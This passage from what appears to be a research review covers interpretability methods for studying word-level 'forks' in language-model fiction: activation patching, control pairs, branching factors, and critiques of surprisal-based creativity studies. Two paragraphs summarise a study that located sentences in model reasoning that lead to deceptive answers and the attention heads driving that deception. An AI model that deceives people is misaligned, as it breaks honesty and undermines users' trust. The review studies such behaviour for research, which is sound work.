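At a fork, researchers can compare two runs of the same model that share every word up to a certain point, differ in the next word, and tend to end differently. Such pairs suit experiments inside the network, where it is often hard to find two runs that differ in only one respect. No published study appears to have done such an experiment on a freely written story, but studies of factual prompts, deception and rhyme have tried most of the steps.

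The main method is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its counterpart from another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts. A model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but swaps in one activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation held enough of the information that distinguishes the prompts to change the output. If it stays at "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. Each activation belongs to one token and one layer (a stage in the network's processing of that token), so a full experiment repeats the patch at many tokens and layers.

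Prompts that a researcher writes can differ in unintended ways, as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum also differ in age and shape. At a fork, the model writes both runs itself. In Nora's story, "opened" and "hid" follow exactly the same words, and the model was fairly likely to write either. But within a sentence or two, one text may be about a second family and the other about a mattress, so the patches should go at the fork or soon after it.

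### Choosing the words to compare

The forking pair is "opened" (probability 0.75) and "hid" (0.25). Nora learned her father's secret in 90% of continuations after "opened" and 10% after "hid". The researcher should confirm these rates on fresh continuations before patching anything.

The experiment also needs a control pair that doesn't fork. Swapping any word changes the activations, so a patch might affect the later text for reasons that have nothing to do with the plot. Suppose another version of the opening has "She made herself some", with probabilities of 0.75 for "tea" and 0.25 for "toast", and Nora learns the secret 70% of the time after either. This pair then has the same entropy and surprisals as the forking pair. *The Direction of Ignorance* describes individual neurons, found in earlier research, that adjust how confident a model's predictions are. If the pairs differed in probability,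 the experiment might just find those neurons.

"Sofa" and "couch" would be a weaker control because they mean nearly the same thing. Comparing them with "opened" and "hid" might show only that the network represents the meanings of words. "Tea" and "toast" have different meanings but no effect on whether Nora learns the secret. A real experiment would need dozens of pairs of each kind, because any one pair has its own peculiarities.

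Checking that readers notice the fork would also help. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, did this for deception. They resampled the written reasoning of four models to find sentences that made a deceptive answer much more likely, then showed people extracts of the reasoning. Most readers predicted deception in 26% of cases when the extract stopped just before such a sentence, and in 79% when it included the sentence. Readers of Nora's story could likewise predict whether she will learn the secret, with and without the word "hid".

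### Before the word and after it

Patching before the word and patching after it answer different questions.

| | Before the word | After the word |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did "opened" have a 75% chance and "hid" 25%? | How does the model build a story around the word? |
| Runs to compare | The original opening and an edited one | The "opened" branch and the "hid" branch |
| Place of the patch | The last token before the draw, "she" | The chosen word, or a token after it |
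| Main measurement | The probabilities of the two words | How often Nora learns the secret |

Patching between the two branches before the word where they split would have no effect, because their activations are still identical. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, confirmed this with a small Qwen model. Across repeated runs of the same prompt, the next-token probabilities were identical at the first step and diverged only after the runs had written different tokens.

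To study the weighting, the second run has to come from a slightly different text. Suppose that changing "her father's desk" to "her brother's desk" lowers the probability of "opened" from 0.75 to 0.35. The researcher runs the original opening again, but at "she" swaps in one layer's activation from the edited version. If the probability of "opened" is now 0.55, the patch has reproduced half the effect of the edit:

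share = (p_patched − p_original) / (p_edited − p_original) = (0.55 − 0.75) / (0.35 − 0.75) = 0.5

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of this calculation. The share has to be zero before the first layer, because the token "she" is the same in both texts, and one after the last layer, because that layer's output determines the probabilities. The useful result is the layers where the share rises, because they show where information about the desk's owner reaches the position at which the model assigns probabilities to "opened" and "hid".

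*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses a similar design to study why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire. It patches activations between runs with and without the instruction, just before the model would write the word, and measures the change in that word's probability. It also checks that running the patching code without replacing anything reproduces the original probability exactly, which any such experiment should do.

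When many words compete, the probability of a single word may miss much of a patch's effect. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) measures the divergence between the whole next-token distributions with and without the patch. It uses this measure because its model passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. The measure also suits fiction, which has no correct next word, but it shows only how much the distribution changed, not which words became more likely.

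The outcome distribution can also be used to check whether the patch changed only the weighting. If it did, the continuations after each word should be the same as before. With "opened" now at 0.55, Nora should learn the secret in 0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 10%, or 54%, of continuations, down from 70%. If resampling gives 40% instead, the patch must also have affected what the model does after the word, which is possible because later tokens can draw on the patched activation at "she".

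### Following a word that is already there

Once "opened" or "hid" is in the text, the branches have different activations, so patching between them can have an effect. The researcher leaves "opened" in the text, replaces its activation in one layer with the one from "hid", and lets the model write the rest. If Nora learns the secret in 50% of continuations, the patch has moved the outcome halfway from the 90% for "opened" to the 10% for "hid".

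Results at either end of the model would be trivial. A patch before the first layer amounts to swapping the word itself, so it should have the full effect. A patch after the last layer can change only the next token, because later tokens never use that layer's output. The informative results would be the layer at which patching the word stops working, and whether patching a later token starts to work instead. Ma and Rui found such a shift in Gemma-3-27B when it wrote couplets. Up to about layer 30, they could change the coming rhyme by patching the last word of the first line, and after that by patching the line break.

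Next-token probabilities are a poor measure of a patch's effect, because both "opened" and "hid" are likely to be followed by "it" or "the". A patch could change whether Nora learns the secret and hardly affect the next token, so the researcher has to resample continuations. For a network with 32 layers, sampling 100 continuations of 200 tokens for each layer requires 640,000 tokens per position. With 100 continuations, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most about 7 percentage points, so a 40-point effect would be clear but a 10-point one would not.

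In the control pair, swapping the activations of "tea" and "toast" should leave Nora's chances at about 70%. The comparison has to use percentage points, because the share formula would divide by a number close to zero. A separate control would insert the activation from "toast" into the "opened" branch. If Nora's chances again fell to 50%, the original patch might have worked by disrupting the story, not by making the model treat the letter as hidden.

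The words that follow a fork also complicate the comparison. If the "hid" branch continues with a mattress, the mattress itself is evidence that Nora hid the letter. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) deals with this by holding the response fixed while changing the prompt. It then patches selected tokens in the response, many of them only white space or punctuation. Patching these tokens reproduced 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the prompt's effect as patching the same number of random tokens. In Nora's story, the fixed text could be "the letter and went downstairs", which fits either word. If a patch at "downstairs" changed the ending, the network would have carried information about the letter forward to an unrelated word.

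Akarlar's experiment is the closest existing template for the whole procedure. He ran 61 prompts 20 times each and found 27 that produced at least two correct and two false answers. For eight of these, he took an activation from just after the first generated token in one run and inserted it into a run with the opposite result. At the most effective layers, inserting a correct activation made a false run correct in 33% of trials, while inserting a false activation made a correct run false in 88%. Akarlar concludes that it is easy to push a run into a false answer and hard to correct it afterwards.

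The evidence for this asymmetry is weak. Akarlar's controls all concern the correction of false runs, so they don't show how often an irrelevant patch makes a correct run go wrong. Without a patch, the model answered correctly in only 10% of attempts, so a small disturbance may have been enough to return it to its usual wrong answer. Each rate also comes from only 24 trials, and the paper gives three different success rates (33%, 29% and 12.5%) for correcting false runs at the same layer and step. Because the prompts were factual, the experiment's design is more useful than its results for studying fiction.

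Merrill and Srivastava also combined resampling with patching, on a much larger scale. They drew 50 continuations after each sentence they tested and looked for changes of more than 30 percentage points in the rate of deception. To save computation, they started with a binary search and then focused on the largest jump, testing about 14 sentences per text instead of 40 to 70. They then found small sets of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Patching fewer than 10% of the heads made the models less likely to turn to deception, even in situations not used to select the heads. Researchers can therefore trace a shift in an outcome distribution to particular components. But Merrill and Srivastava tested whole sentences, and a program could label each outcome because the rules of each situation defined deception. Their search would also miss the gradual drift common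 in the StoryCloze stories.

Even a successful experiment on what happens after the word is sampled may not reveal much about the choice. The activations are the same whether the sampler drew "hid" or a researcher typed it, so the network processes its own word just as it would process a word in a human author's story. The experiment may therefore explain how the model understands stories in general rather than how it came to write this one.

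Someone could reply that making good use of an accident is also creative. A painter who spills paint and builds a picture around the stain has done more than the person in Gaut's example, who was merely lucky. On that view, how the model develops the hidden letter is part of the creative act, while the weighting explains only why hiding it was a real possibility. The two experiments would then study different parts of the same act.

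### What interventions on literary text have shown

Most experiments on stories change the model throughout a text instead of at one word. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for components that contribute to "narrativity", which they define as the average of 1-to-5 ratings for the prominence of characters, the sequence of events and the vividness of the world. They examined attention heads, neurons (the network's individual units) and the kind of features that the Anthropic researchers used to study rhyme.

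Liu and colleagues selected components that were more active on more narrative texts. They then ablated all the selected components of one kind together and measured how much worse the model became at predicting 394 other texts, which people had rated. The table shows the correlation between a text's narrativity and how much worse the model predicted it.

| Ablated components | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
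|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Neurons | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Features | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Ablating the same number of random components gave correlations between −0.06 and 0.07. Part of this large difference comes from how the components were selected. If a component is nearly inactive on a recipe and very active on a story, switching it off can hardly affect the recipe. Random components don't have this property. A stricter control would use components that respond equally strongly to some other property of a text, such as its amount of punctuation. This matters because some of the selected components seemed to respond to full stops and sentence endings.

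The effect on writing is easier to interpret. When Liu and colleagues ablated the features and asked Gemma and Llama for stories, the three ratings, which were given by language models, fell by 1.0 to 1.9 points, compared with at most 0.44 for random ablation. In one example, the narrator of Llama's story about repairing a bicycle swerved to avoid a car and hit a pothole. With the character-related features ablated, Llama wrote repair instructions instead.

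So these components help determine whether a model writes a story at all, but "opened" and "hid" both lead to stories. Ablating 1,211 features at once, as Liu and colleagues did in Llama, might remove Nora altogether without showing what favours one word over the other. Liu and colleagues make causal claims only about whole sets of features. An experiment at a fork could start with their features but would have to test them one at a time or in small groups.

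Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) dealt more directly with plot in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They trained probes to predict the type of the next event from a model's activations, and used one probe to steer a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model towards or away from social events, which change a relationship between characters. At the second-highest strength, steering towards social events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24. The changes were larger at the highest strength, but some stories became repetitive or had no events. The method failed with a Gemma model, although the probes predicted its next event types well.

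Jung and colleagues steered every token of the story, so they don't claim that the activation at any one point determines the next event. The steering also changed the shares of other kinds of event. They add that a single finished story can't show how a model represents the alternatives. A fork could help because it supplies two continuations of the same text.

### Neurons for literary style

Style is another possible target. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, compared how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, processed Herman Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and an imitation by GPT-4. Of 32,768 neurons in the later layers, 27,122 responded differently to the two texts at the 5% significance level, compared with about 1,600 expected by chance. But ablating some of these neurons often seemed to improve the model's own prose. When Enkhbayar ablated 50 of them in one layer,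 a style score rose from 0.793 to 0.997.

The score combines the proportion of short words, the length of sentences and the density of commas. A dull or incoherent passage could score very well, and no readers judged the output. The model wrote only 250 tokens from each of three prompts, all taken from *Bartleby*. The sample of its unmodified output reproduces part of Melville's opening almost word for word, so the baseline there is partly Melville's own prose. Removing one or five neurons made the score worse, removing two had no effect, and removing ten made it better. There was no comparison with removing random neurons, so this pattern could easily be noise.

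The count of 27,122 is also doubtful. Enkhbayar reports dividing each 14,000-word text into 512-token chunks that overlap by 128 tokens, which would give roughly 50 chunks per text, but he reports 156 and 153. The chunks probably overlapped much more, in which case neighbouring chunks largely repeat each other and the tests overstate significance. He also gives the largest effect size as 1.4 in the main text but 3.12 in the tables. A difference between one story by Melville and one imitation can't be attributed to literary quality, because the texts also differ in vocabulary, period and subject.

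Enkhbayar's broader conclusion is still sound. A component that responds to good prose that the model reads need not help the model write it. So in an experiment at a fork, a researcher who finds a neuron that is more active after "hid" than after "opened" still has to change the neuron's activation and see whether the story changes.

### Changing the odds of a single word

Two studies measure the weighting of individual words. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on public-domain books. To test whether an internal feature does what its label suggests, the researchers take a passage and two possible next tokens, one that fits the label and a plausible alternative. They add the feature to the model's activations and measure the change in the difference between the two tokens' scores:

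J = score(fitting token) − score(alternative)

This difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. For "hid" against "opened", J would be ln(0.25 / 0.75), or about −1.10. If adding a feature for concealment raised J by 1.10, the two words would become equally likely. This is a direct test of weighting in fiction, and would be a good way to search for features that matter at a fork. However, it shows how adding a feature changes the odds, not how much the feature contributed to the original odds. It also measures only the next token, so it can't distinguish a choice that changes the story, such as "opened" or "hid", from one that may not, such as "tea" or "toast".

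*The Direction of Ignorance* does include a case in which a changed word led to a different result, though only in maths. Its authors found that a single direction in a model's final activations corresponds to how common each word is in ordinary text. Strengthening that direction makes common words more likely, whatever the context. A word's probability is roughly proportional to the product of two factors:

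p(w) ∝ f(w)^λ × L(w)

Here f(w) is the word's overall frequency, L(w) is the support it gets from the context, and λ is the strength of the preference for common words. The intervention multiplies λ by a number α. In the earlier birthday-party problem, "invited" had a probability of 16%, and setting α to 0.65 was enough to make it more probable than the comma.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a comma is 1,000 times as common as "invited" and twice as likely in this context, and that λ is 0.5. Reducing λ by 35% multiplies the comma's odds by 1,000^(−0.175), or about 0.30. Its odds against "invited" fall from 2:1 to 0.6:1, so "invited" becomes the more likely token even though the support from the context hasn't changed.

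On 1,536 school maths problems, the same setting removed about 14% of the small Llama model's errors, which would raise its accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. Changes of the same size in a random direction only lowered its accuracy. When the researchers repeated the test on nine models, each improved at its best setting, but only two of the improvements were statistically significant. Choosing the best of several settings also makes the improvement look larger than it is.

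Nobody has reported what this intervention does to stories. It would probably favour rarer words everywhere, including "settee" over "sofa", so it might make the vocabulary more unusual without changing the plot. A control pair of words with the same difference in frequency but no effect on the plot would help to separate changes in vocabulary from changes in plot.

None of these studies isolates a single creative choice at a fork. The experiments on stories either alter the model throughout the text or stop at the next token. The experiments that track how changing a word or sentence affects the outcome use maths, factual prompts or deception.

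Choosing a model would be one of the harder decisions in a first attempt. Patching requires access to the activations, which rules out most commercial systems. Liu and colleagues left GPT-2 Small out of their writing experiments because it couldn't write coherently, so the very smallest models are unsuitable. Instruction-tuned models write better stories, but Yang and colleagues found that they often have little uncertainty left. A base model with several billion parameters, writing very short stories, may be the most practical compromise.

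## Do writers and models differ where the next word is uncertain?

If models tend to write the expected word where a good writer would choose another, their forks may reveal little about the choices that matter in fiction. Peiqi Sui tested for this difference in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* by comparing sentences from published stories with sentences that models wrote in their place. The models' sentences were far more predictable, but much of the difference comes from how the study measured it.

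The hypothesis comes from literary theory. Keats admired writers who could remain in doubt without reaching for facts, and the critic William Empson valued ambiguity in poetry. Sui suggests that training models to give clear, factual answers removes this quality. However, Keats and Empson were not writing about next-word probabilities. A sentence of predictable words can have two meanings, and a random word can be surprising without being ambiguous. Sui acknowledges that token-level measures can't fully separate useful ambiguity from text to which a model assigns low probability.

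### The author's next sentence and the model's

Sui used stories published in *The New Yorker* between 2010 and 2019, and a public collection that skilled writers produced in workshops. Sui left out stories longer than 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, so the *New Yorker* sample contains only the magazine's shorter fiction.

The experiment goes through each story one sentence at a time. A model reads everything before a given sentence, writes a continuation with exactly as many tokens as the author's sentence, and then scores both versions. Sui repeated this with 28 open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including base models, instruction-tuned models and "thinking" models trained to reason in writing. Each continuation starts from the author's text, so the study compares single sentences and not whole stories.

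The simplest measure is the average surprisal of the words in the sentence. A second measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), estimates how much the story so far helps to predict them. For a sentence of n tokens:

PMI = (1/n) Σ ln [p(token | story and sentence so far) / p(token | sentence so far)]

Suppose that Nora has just found the letter. The author's next sentence is "She ate it", and the model's is "She opened it". With invented probabilities, and surprisal and PMI in nats:

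| Word | Probability with the story | Probability without it | Surprisal | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She" (both) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| "ate" (author) | 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.61 | 0.69 |
| "opened" (model) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| "it" (both) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 2.08 |

The author's sentence has an average surprisal of 1.84 nats, 3.4 times the model's 0.54. Its average PMI is lower, at 1.69 compared with 2.76, because the story only doubles the probability of the author's word "ate" but makes the model's word "opened" fifty times as likely.

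The real results were similar. Depending on the model and the collection, the writers' sentences were typically 2.0 to 3.9 times as surprising as the model's own, and their PMI was 1.4 to 2.6 nats lower. The gaps in surprisal were wider for *The New Yorker* than for the workshop stories.

Sui also ran eight instruction-tuned models on student essays, news articles and amateur fiction from Reddit. The surprisal ratio was about 3 in all three genres, so it isn't specific to fiction. The PMI gap was wider for fiction (2.15 nats) than for essays and news (about 1.7). This suggests that models follow the preceding text more closely than human writers do, especially in stories, although the comparison uses only one collection.

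### Why scoring its own text favours the model

When a model scores text, its own sentences should come out as more predictable than anyone else's, even if the other writer is no more adventurous. Suppose that at some point a model would write "opened" 90% of the time and "hid" 10%, and an author would do the reverse. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.33 nats. Under the model's probabilities, the model's words have an average surprisal of 0.33 nats and the author's words average 2.08, or 6.4 times as much. If we could use the author's probabilities instead, the model's words would average 6.4 times as much as the author's.

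In general, the average surprisal of an author's words under a model has two parts:

average surprisal = H(author) + KL(author ‖ model)

The first part is the author's entropy, and the second measures how far the author's probabilities differ from the model's. The second part is zero for the model's own words. A ratio of 2 or 3 may therefore mean that authors choose from a wider range of words, that they choose differently from the model, or both.

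To check for this bias, Sui had a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, score sentences by the authors and by four other models. The authors' sentences were still more surprising, but only by a factor of 1.02 to 1.16. The PMI gaps also shrank, though by less. The table shows the authors' typical score minus the model's, in nats, for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Model | Surprisal, self-scored | Surprisal, scored by Llama | PMI, self-scored | PMI, scored by Llama |
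|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.00 | 0.26 | −1.56 | −0.42 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.08 | 0.05 | −2.20 | −0.46 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.18 | 0.37 | −1.95 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.82 | 0.37 | −1.87 | −0.62 |

With the separate scorer, 2% to 20% of the surprisal gap remained, compared with 21% to 33% of the PMI gap. These percentages are approximate because the self-scored figures are medians of differences, while the separately scored ones are differences between medians. More of the PMI gap remained because PMI subtracts how predictable a word is without the story. If an author uses a rare word that the scorer would rate as unlikely anywhere, its probability is low both with and without the story, so the effect largely cancels.

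For this reason, Sui treats PMI as the main evidence, but the subtraction doesn't remove all of the bias. In the example with "opened" and "hid", suppose each word would have a 50% probability without the story. The model's choices then have an average PMI of 0.37 nats, and the author's average −1.39. The story influenced the author as strongly as it influenced the model, but in the opposite direction, and the author's lower PMI makes it look as if the author ignored the story.

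The software may also have widened the PMI gap, because it supplied exact probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. When an author's word wasn't among them, Sui gave it a log probability 2 nats below that of the 20th token. Sui argues that this substitute usually cancels in PMI because the same value appears in both terms. But the 20th token's probability can differ with and without the story. If it is 0.0001 with the story and 0.002 without, every unlisted word gets a PMI of −3.0, whatever its real probabilities are. Authors used more unlisted words than models did, so this could make their PMI look too low. The separate scorer had the same limit.

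Llama's scores may also be biased toward rating other models' sentences as more predictable if models tend to make similar choices, as the studies of repeated plots suggest. The remaining PMI gap is still the study's best evidence that models and authors differ, but it is much smaller than the headline figures.

### What counts as a "decision point"?

Sui also claims that human choices are less predictable than a model's at "high-entropy decision points", which would be directly relevant to forks if true. The evidence comes from a third measure, which Sui adapted from van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*.

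Van der Poel and colleagues wanted to stop models from adding unsupported claims to one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. In the better of their two models, average entropy was 3.12 at the first word of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported words. When entropy passes a threshold, their method penalises words that would be likely without the article. This favours words that depend on the article, whereas Sui regards less dependence on the preceding text as a sign of better fiction.

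Sui's version doesn't use entropy. It calls a token a decision point if its surprisal exceeds 2 nats, meaning that the model gave the word a probability below 13.5%. The earlier examples show how much this changes:

| Word | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Entropy at the position (nats) | "Decision point"? | Effect on the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hid" | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.56 | No | Large |
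| "spaceship" | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.21 | No | Large |
| "settee" | 0.125 | 2.08 | 1.21 | Yes | Small |
| "malignant" | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | Yes | Large |

The same position can also be a decision point in the author's version but not in the model's, because the label depends on which word each wrote.

The measure, which Sui calls conditional PMI, is:

CPMI = average surprisal + (1/n) Σ ln p(token | sentence so far), summed only over tokens with surprisal above 2 nats

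For a word above the threshold, the two terms combine to give minus its PMI. Every other word contributes its surprisal. "She ate it" therefore scores (0.69 − 0.69 + 0.22) / 3, or 0.07, while "She opened it" scores 0.54. Differences in the score are hard to interpret because a word just below the threshold adds almost 2 nats to the total, while a slightly less likely word subtracts its PMI.

The results were also mixed when the models scored their own text. On the *New Yorker* stories, the difference between authors and models was positive for 16 of the 28 models and negative for 12. It was negative for all four models that Llama scored.

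An appendix to the study tries to locate the PMI gap. For each model, it compares the size of the gap with the size of the difference in the formula's second term. If that difference is clearly larger than the gap, Sui labels the gap as concentrated at decision points. If it is clearly smaller, Sui labels the gap as spread across the whole text, including predictable "filler". Only 8 of the 28 models have the decision-point label, and 7 of those are instruction-tuned or thinking models. Another 16 have the filler label, and the remaining 4 are labeled roughly uniform.

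The appendix also says that humans rely on context more where the next word is uncertain, which is hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that they are less predictable there. In any case, the second term can't measure how much a writer relies on the story, because its probabilities are all calculated without the story. It becomes more negative whenever a text has more words above the threshold, and human authors' texts have more of them. In Nora's case, the term differs by 1.77 nats between the two sentences, although the story barely raised the probability of "ate".

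A more direct test would group positions by their entropy before looking at the author's word. Since entropy is the expected surprisal of the model's own draw, the test needs no new sentences from the model. At each position, we can calculate:

excess surprisal = surprisal of the author's word − entropy

If the excess were largest at high-entropy positions, writers would differ from the model mainly where the next word is uncertain. If it were largest at low-entropy positions, the difference would come mainly from words to which the model gave almost no probability, and resampling could test whether those words lead to different stories. In either case, the excess would measure only how far a writer departs from one model, since nobody knows which other words the writer considered.

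### Do more surprising sentences score higher for quality?

High surprisal in an author's sentence could be noise, so Sui tested whether it was related to quality. The quality scores came from a reward model, a small network trained to predict which of two pieces of creative writing an expert would prefer.

The table shows the rank correlation between quality and each measure, averaged across all the models and three collections. The third collection is the Reddit fiction, which Sui tested with eight models.

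| | Surprisal | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences by human writers | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Sentences by models | 0.11 | −0.08 |

More surprising sentences scored slightly higher, and sentences that depended more on the preceding text scored slightly lower. The paper's main conclusion is that the gap "strongly correlates with writing quality", but the appendix describes the same relationship as modest. Modest is more accurate, because a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in rank.

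In human writing, the correlation between surprisal and quality also differed between collections. It was 0.11 in the workshop stories and 0.12 in the Reddit fiction, but only 0.02 in *The New Yorker*, where it wasn't significant for any model. Sui suggests that the magazine's stories may already be near the best level of surprise. The reward model may also be poor at distinguishing between professionally edited passages.

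The scoring method probably weakens the correlations. The reward model scored the preceding text and the new sentence together, in passages of 150 to 400 words, while surprisal covered only the new sentence. Most of each scored passage was the author's earlier writing, even when a model had written the last sentence, so an effect of that sentence on quality would be hard to detect.

Sui emphasises that the correlations point the same way across 28 models. For human writing, however, all 28 models scored the same stories, which is closer to repeating one measurement with similar instruments than to running 28 independent studies. The significance tests also appear to count overlapping passages from the same story as separate observations.

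Sui also looked for a "sweet spot", a level of surprisal above which quality stops rising and starts to fall. For human writing, a curve with a peak fitted in 22 of 64 combinations of model and collection, all from the workshop stories. The average peak was about two standard deviations above the mean surprisal. If surprisal followed a normal distribution, only about 2% of passages would lie beyond that point, so there is little data on what happens after the peak. On average, adding the curved term explained less than an additional 1% of the variation in quality.

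None of this shows that making a sentence more surprising would improve it, and Sui doesn't claim that it would. Because the reward model stands in for human judgement, these results also can't show whether readers value surprising choices.

### How many next words does a model have?

The PMI gap shows how models differ from authors, but a search for forks also depends on how many alternatives the model has. The branching factor, the measure Yang and colleagues used to compare base and instruction-tuned models, gives an average:

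B = exp(H(text) / N)

H(text) is the entropy, in nats, of the distribution over all texts the model could write from a prompt, and N is the number of tokens. The formula is based on a tree with B branches at every step. After N steps, the tree has B^N endpoints. Setting B^N equal to exp(H(text)), the effective number of texts, and solving for B gives the branching factor.

Small differences in the branching factor B compound over a whole text. With a branching factor of 1.2, a 100-token text has the equivalent of about 83 million equally likely versions. With 2.4, it has about 10³⁸. Even among the 83 million, many versions could differ only in wording, so the count doesn't measure how many different plots are available.

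Calculating entropy at every position of a long text takes a lot of memory, so Yang and colleagues use the average surprisal of the model's own words instead. At each token, surprisal differs from entropy by an amount that averages zero over possible draws. These differences are uncorrelated, so the variance of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of tokens, and in a long enough text average surprisal nearly equals average entropy. This works only for text sampled from the model. For an author's text, the extra KL term remains, so we can't conclude from the higher surprisal of human writing that authors have a higher branching factor.

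The twofold to fivefold fall in the branching factor after further training happens in stages. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on story writing after each stage in one series of models. It fell from 4.05 to 2.35 when the model learned to imitate example responses, then to 2.17 with either of two common preference-training methods. In the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, however, preference training had a larger effect than imitation. The story task used only 11 plots as prompts, so it covers a narrow range of fiction.

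The branching factor also tends to fall as a text gets longer, in both base and instruction-tuned models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply and then usually fell again as the model continued. They conclude that models generally become more predictable as they condition on more of their own writing, whether or not that text is meaningful. Low entropy late in a story is therefore weak evidence that the model has settled on a plot.

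In a separate test, partway through a task, the model received a message that something unexpected had happened. This also raised the branching factor, although less in heavily trained models. A twist in a story might create new alternatives too, so it may be worth looking for forks just after a twist as well as near the beginning.

### Choosing a model to search for forks

A branching factor of 1.2 means an average entropy of 0.18 nats. A position needs at least 0.20 nats to have an alternative with a probability of 5%, the minimum that Bigelow and colleagues tested. An instruction-tuned model with this branching factor would therefore have no alternatives to test at a position of average entropy. It could still fork at the few positions with higher entropy, but a researcher might need many stories to find enough of them.

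The format of the prompt may matter as much as the choice of model. Yang and colleagues prompted instruction-tuned models in the usual chat format. Sui gave models the raw text of a story to continue, with no instructions, and found that further training had a much smaller effect. Expressed as a number of options, average surprisal on the *New Yorker* stories fell from 3.1 to 2.1 for Gemma-3-4B, the largest relative drop among the 11 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. It rose slightly for Llama-3.1-8B (from 3.0 to 3.4) and Mistral-Small-24B (from 2.9 to 3.0). The studies also differ in their models, prompts and sampling settings, so the chat format may not explain the whole difference. Still, an instruction-tuned model that continues a story as plain text is a reasonable candidate for a fork experiment.

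Model size may also matter. In the OLMo-2 family, further training increased the surprisal ratio between authors and the model by 38% at 7 billion parameters, but by only 8% at 32 billion.

Even a base model can have far fewer plausible next words once its text starts to resemble a chatbot's reply. Yang and colleagues had a small instruction-tuned model supply single words whenever a large base model was uncertain. Most of these words came early in the text, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. Researchers should therefore start the text with the opening of a story rather than a phrase such as "Sure, here is a story".

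Raising the temperature is unlikely to fix the surprisal gap between writers and models. Sui tried temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5 with four instruction-tuned models. For three of them, the writers' sentences stayed at least 1.6 nats more surprising than the model's at every temperature. The gap closed for Llama at 1.5, but only because its output became incoherent. In another test, the model listed five possible continuations with a probability for each, and the software used those probabilities to pick one. This removed the gap in the two models tested, though between 35% and 69% of the lists were unusable. Because the software did not sample the sentences directly from the model's next-token distribution, a fork between them would also be harder to locate at a single word.

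Combining two models is another option. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), describes BACO, a system that switches between a base model and its instruction-tuned version from token to token. BACO balanced diversity and quality better than the single models in the comparison. It would complicate a study of mechanism, though, because the two words at a fork might depend on different networks and on the rule that switches between them.

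Where to start resampling is less certain. Yang and colleagues recommend branching early because a reasoning model did worse on multiple-choice questions when they resampled its answers from a later point. They infer that late departures are more error-prone. But if the sampling settings are the same, a new continuation of a model's own text comes from the same distribution as the original, so it should be equally accurate on average. The drop may instead reflect how they combined the answers. The dissertation reports that early branching gave better results under majority voting, where continuations that share a long opening are likely to share its mistakes. Neither result is a reason to ignore late forks in a story.

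Branching factors depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so values from different model families aren't directly comparable. The safest comparison is between a base model and its own instruction-tuned version, using the same story and candidate words. If "hid" has a 25% probability in the base model and 1% in the tuned one, only the base model has a fork there. Forcing the tuned model to write "hid" would show whether tuning changed what follows the word or only made the word less likely.

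## Do readers value surprising choices?

A reader of Nora's story sees the word "hid", but not that the model gave it a 25% chance or might have written "opened" instead. The experience would be the same if greedy decoding or a person had produced the same text. Readers therefore can't respond directly to the model's entropy, but they can find a word or event unexpected and feel uncertain about what comes next. The model's probabilities help predict these reactions only if those probabilities resemble the reader's expectations.

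Readers can react to the same word in several ways. They may notice that it's unusual, feel suspense, judge the choice creative or enjoy it. If a story said that Nora ate the letter, readers would notice the verb, but some would find it silly. If it said that she hid the letter, few readers would find the verb odd, but some might read on to find out what the letter said.

Surprisal is most clearly linked to what readers notice. *Computational Modeling of Artistic Inspiration* (Sahu and Vechtomova, 2024) cites eye-tracking research in which people often skipped predictable words or looked at them for less time. But readers also slow down at misprints, so extra attention doesn't mean approval.

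### Suspense

Wilmot and Keller (2020), in *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation*, compared two ways to predict suspense. Surprise looks back and measures how unexpected the current sentence is. What they call uncertainty reduction looks ahead to the sentences that might follow. They tried both in a version based on probabilities, from research on how people process words, and in a version based on changes in the state of the story, from work by Ely and colleagues on suspense in games. The second version uses these formulas:

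surprise = (e_t − e_{t−1})²

uncertainty reduction = Σ P(e_{t+1}) × (e_t − e_{t+1})²

Here e_t is the current state, and the sum runs over the possible next states. In a tennis match, the state could be one player's chance of winning. In Nora's story, it could be her chance of learning the secret, which was 70% before the draw, 90% after "opened" and 10% after "hid". Just before the draw, the second formula gives:

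0.75 × (0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.1)² = 0.12

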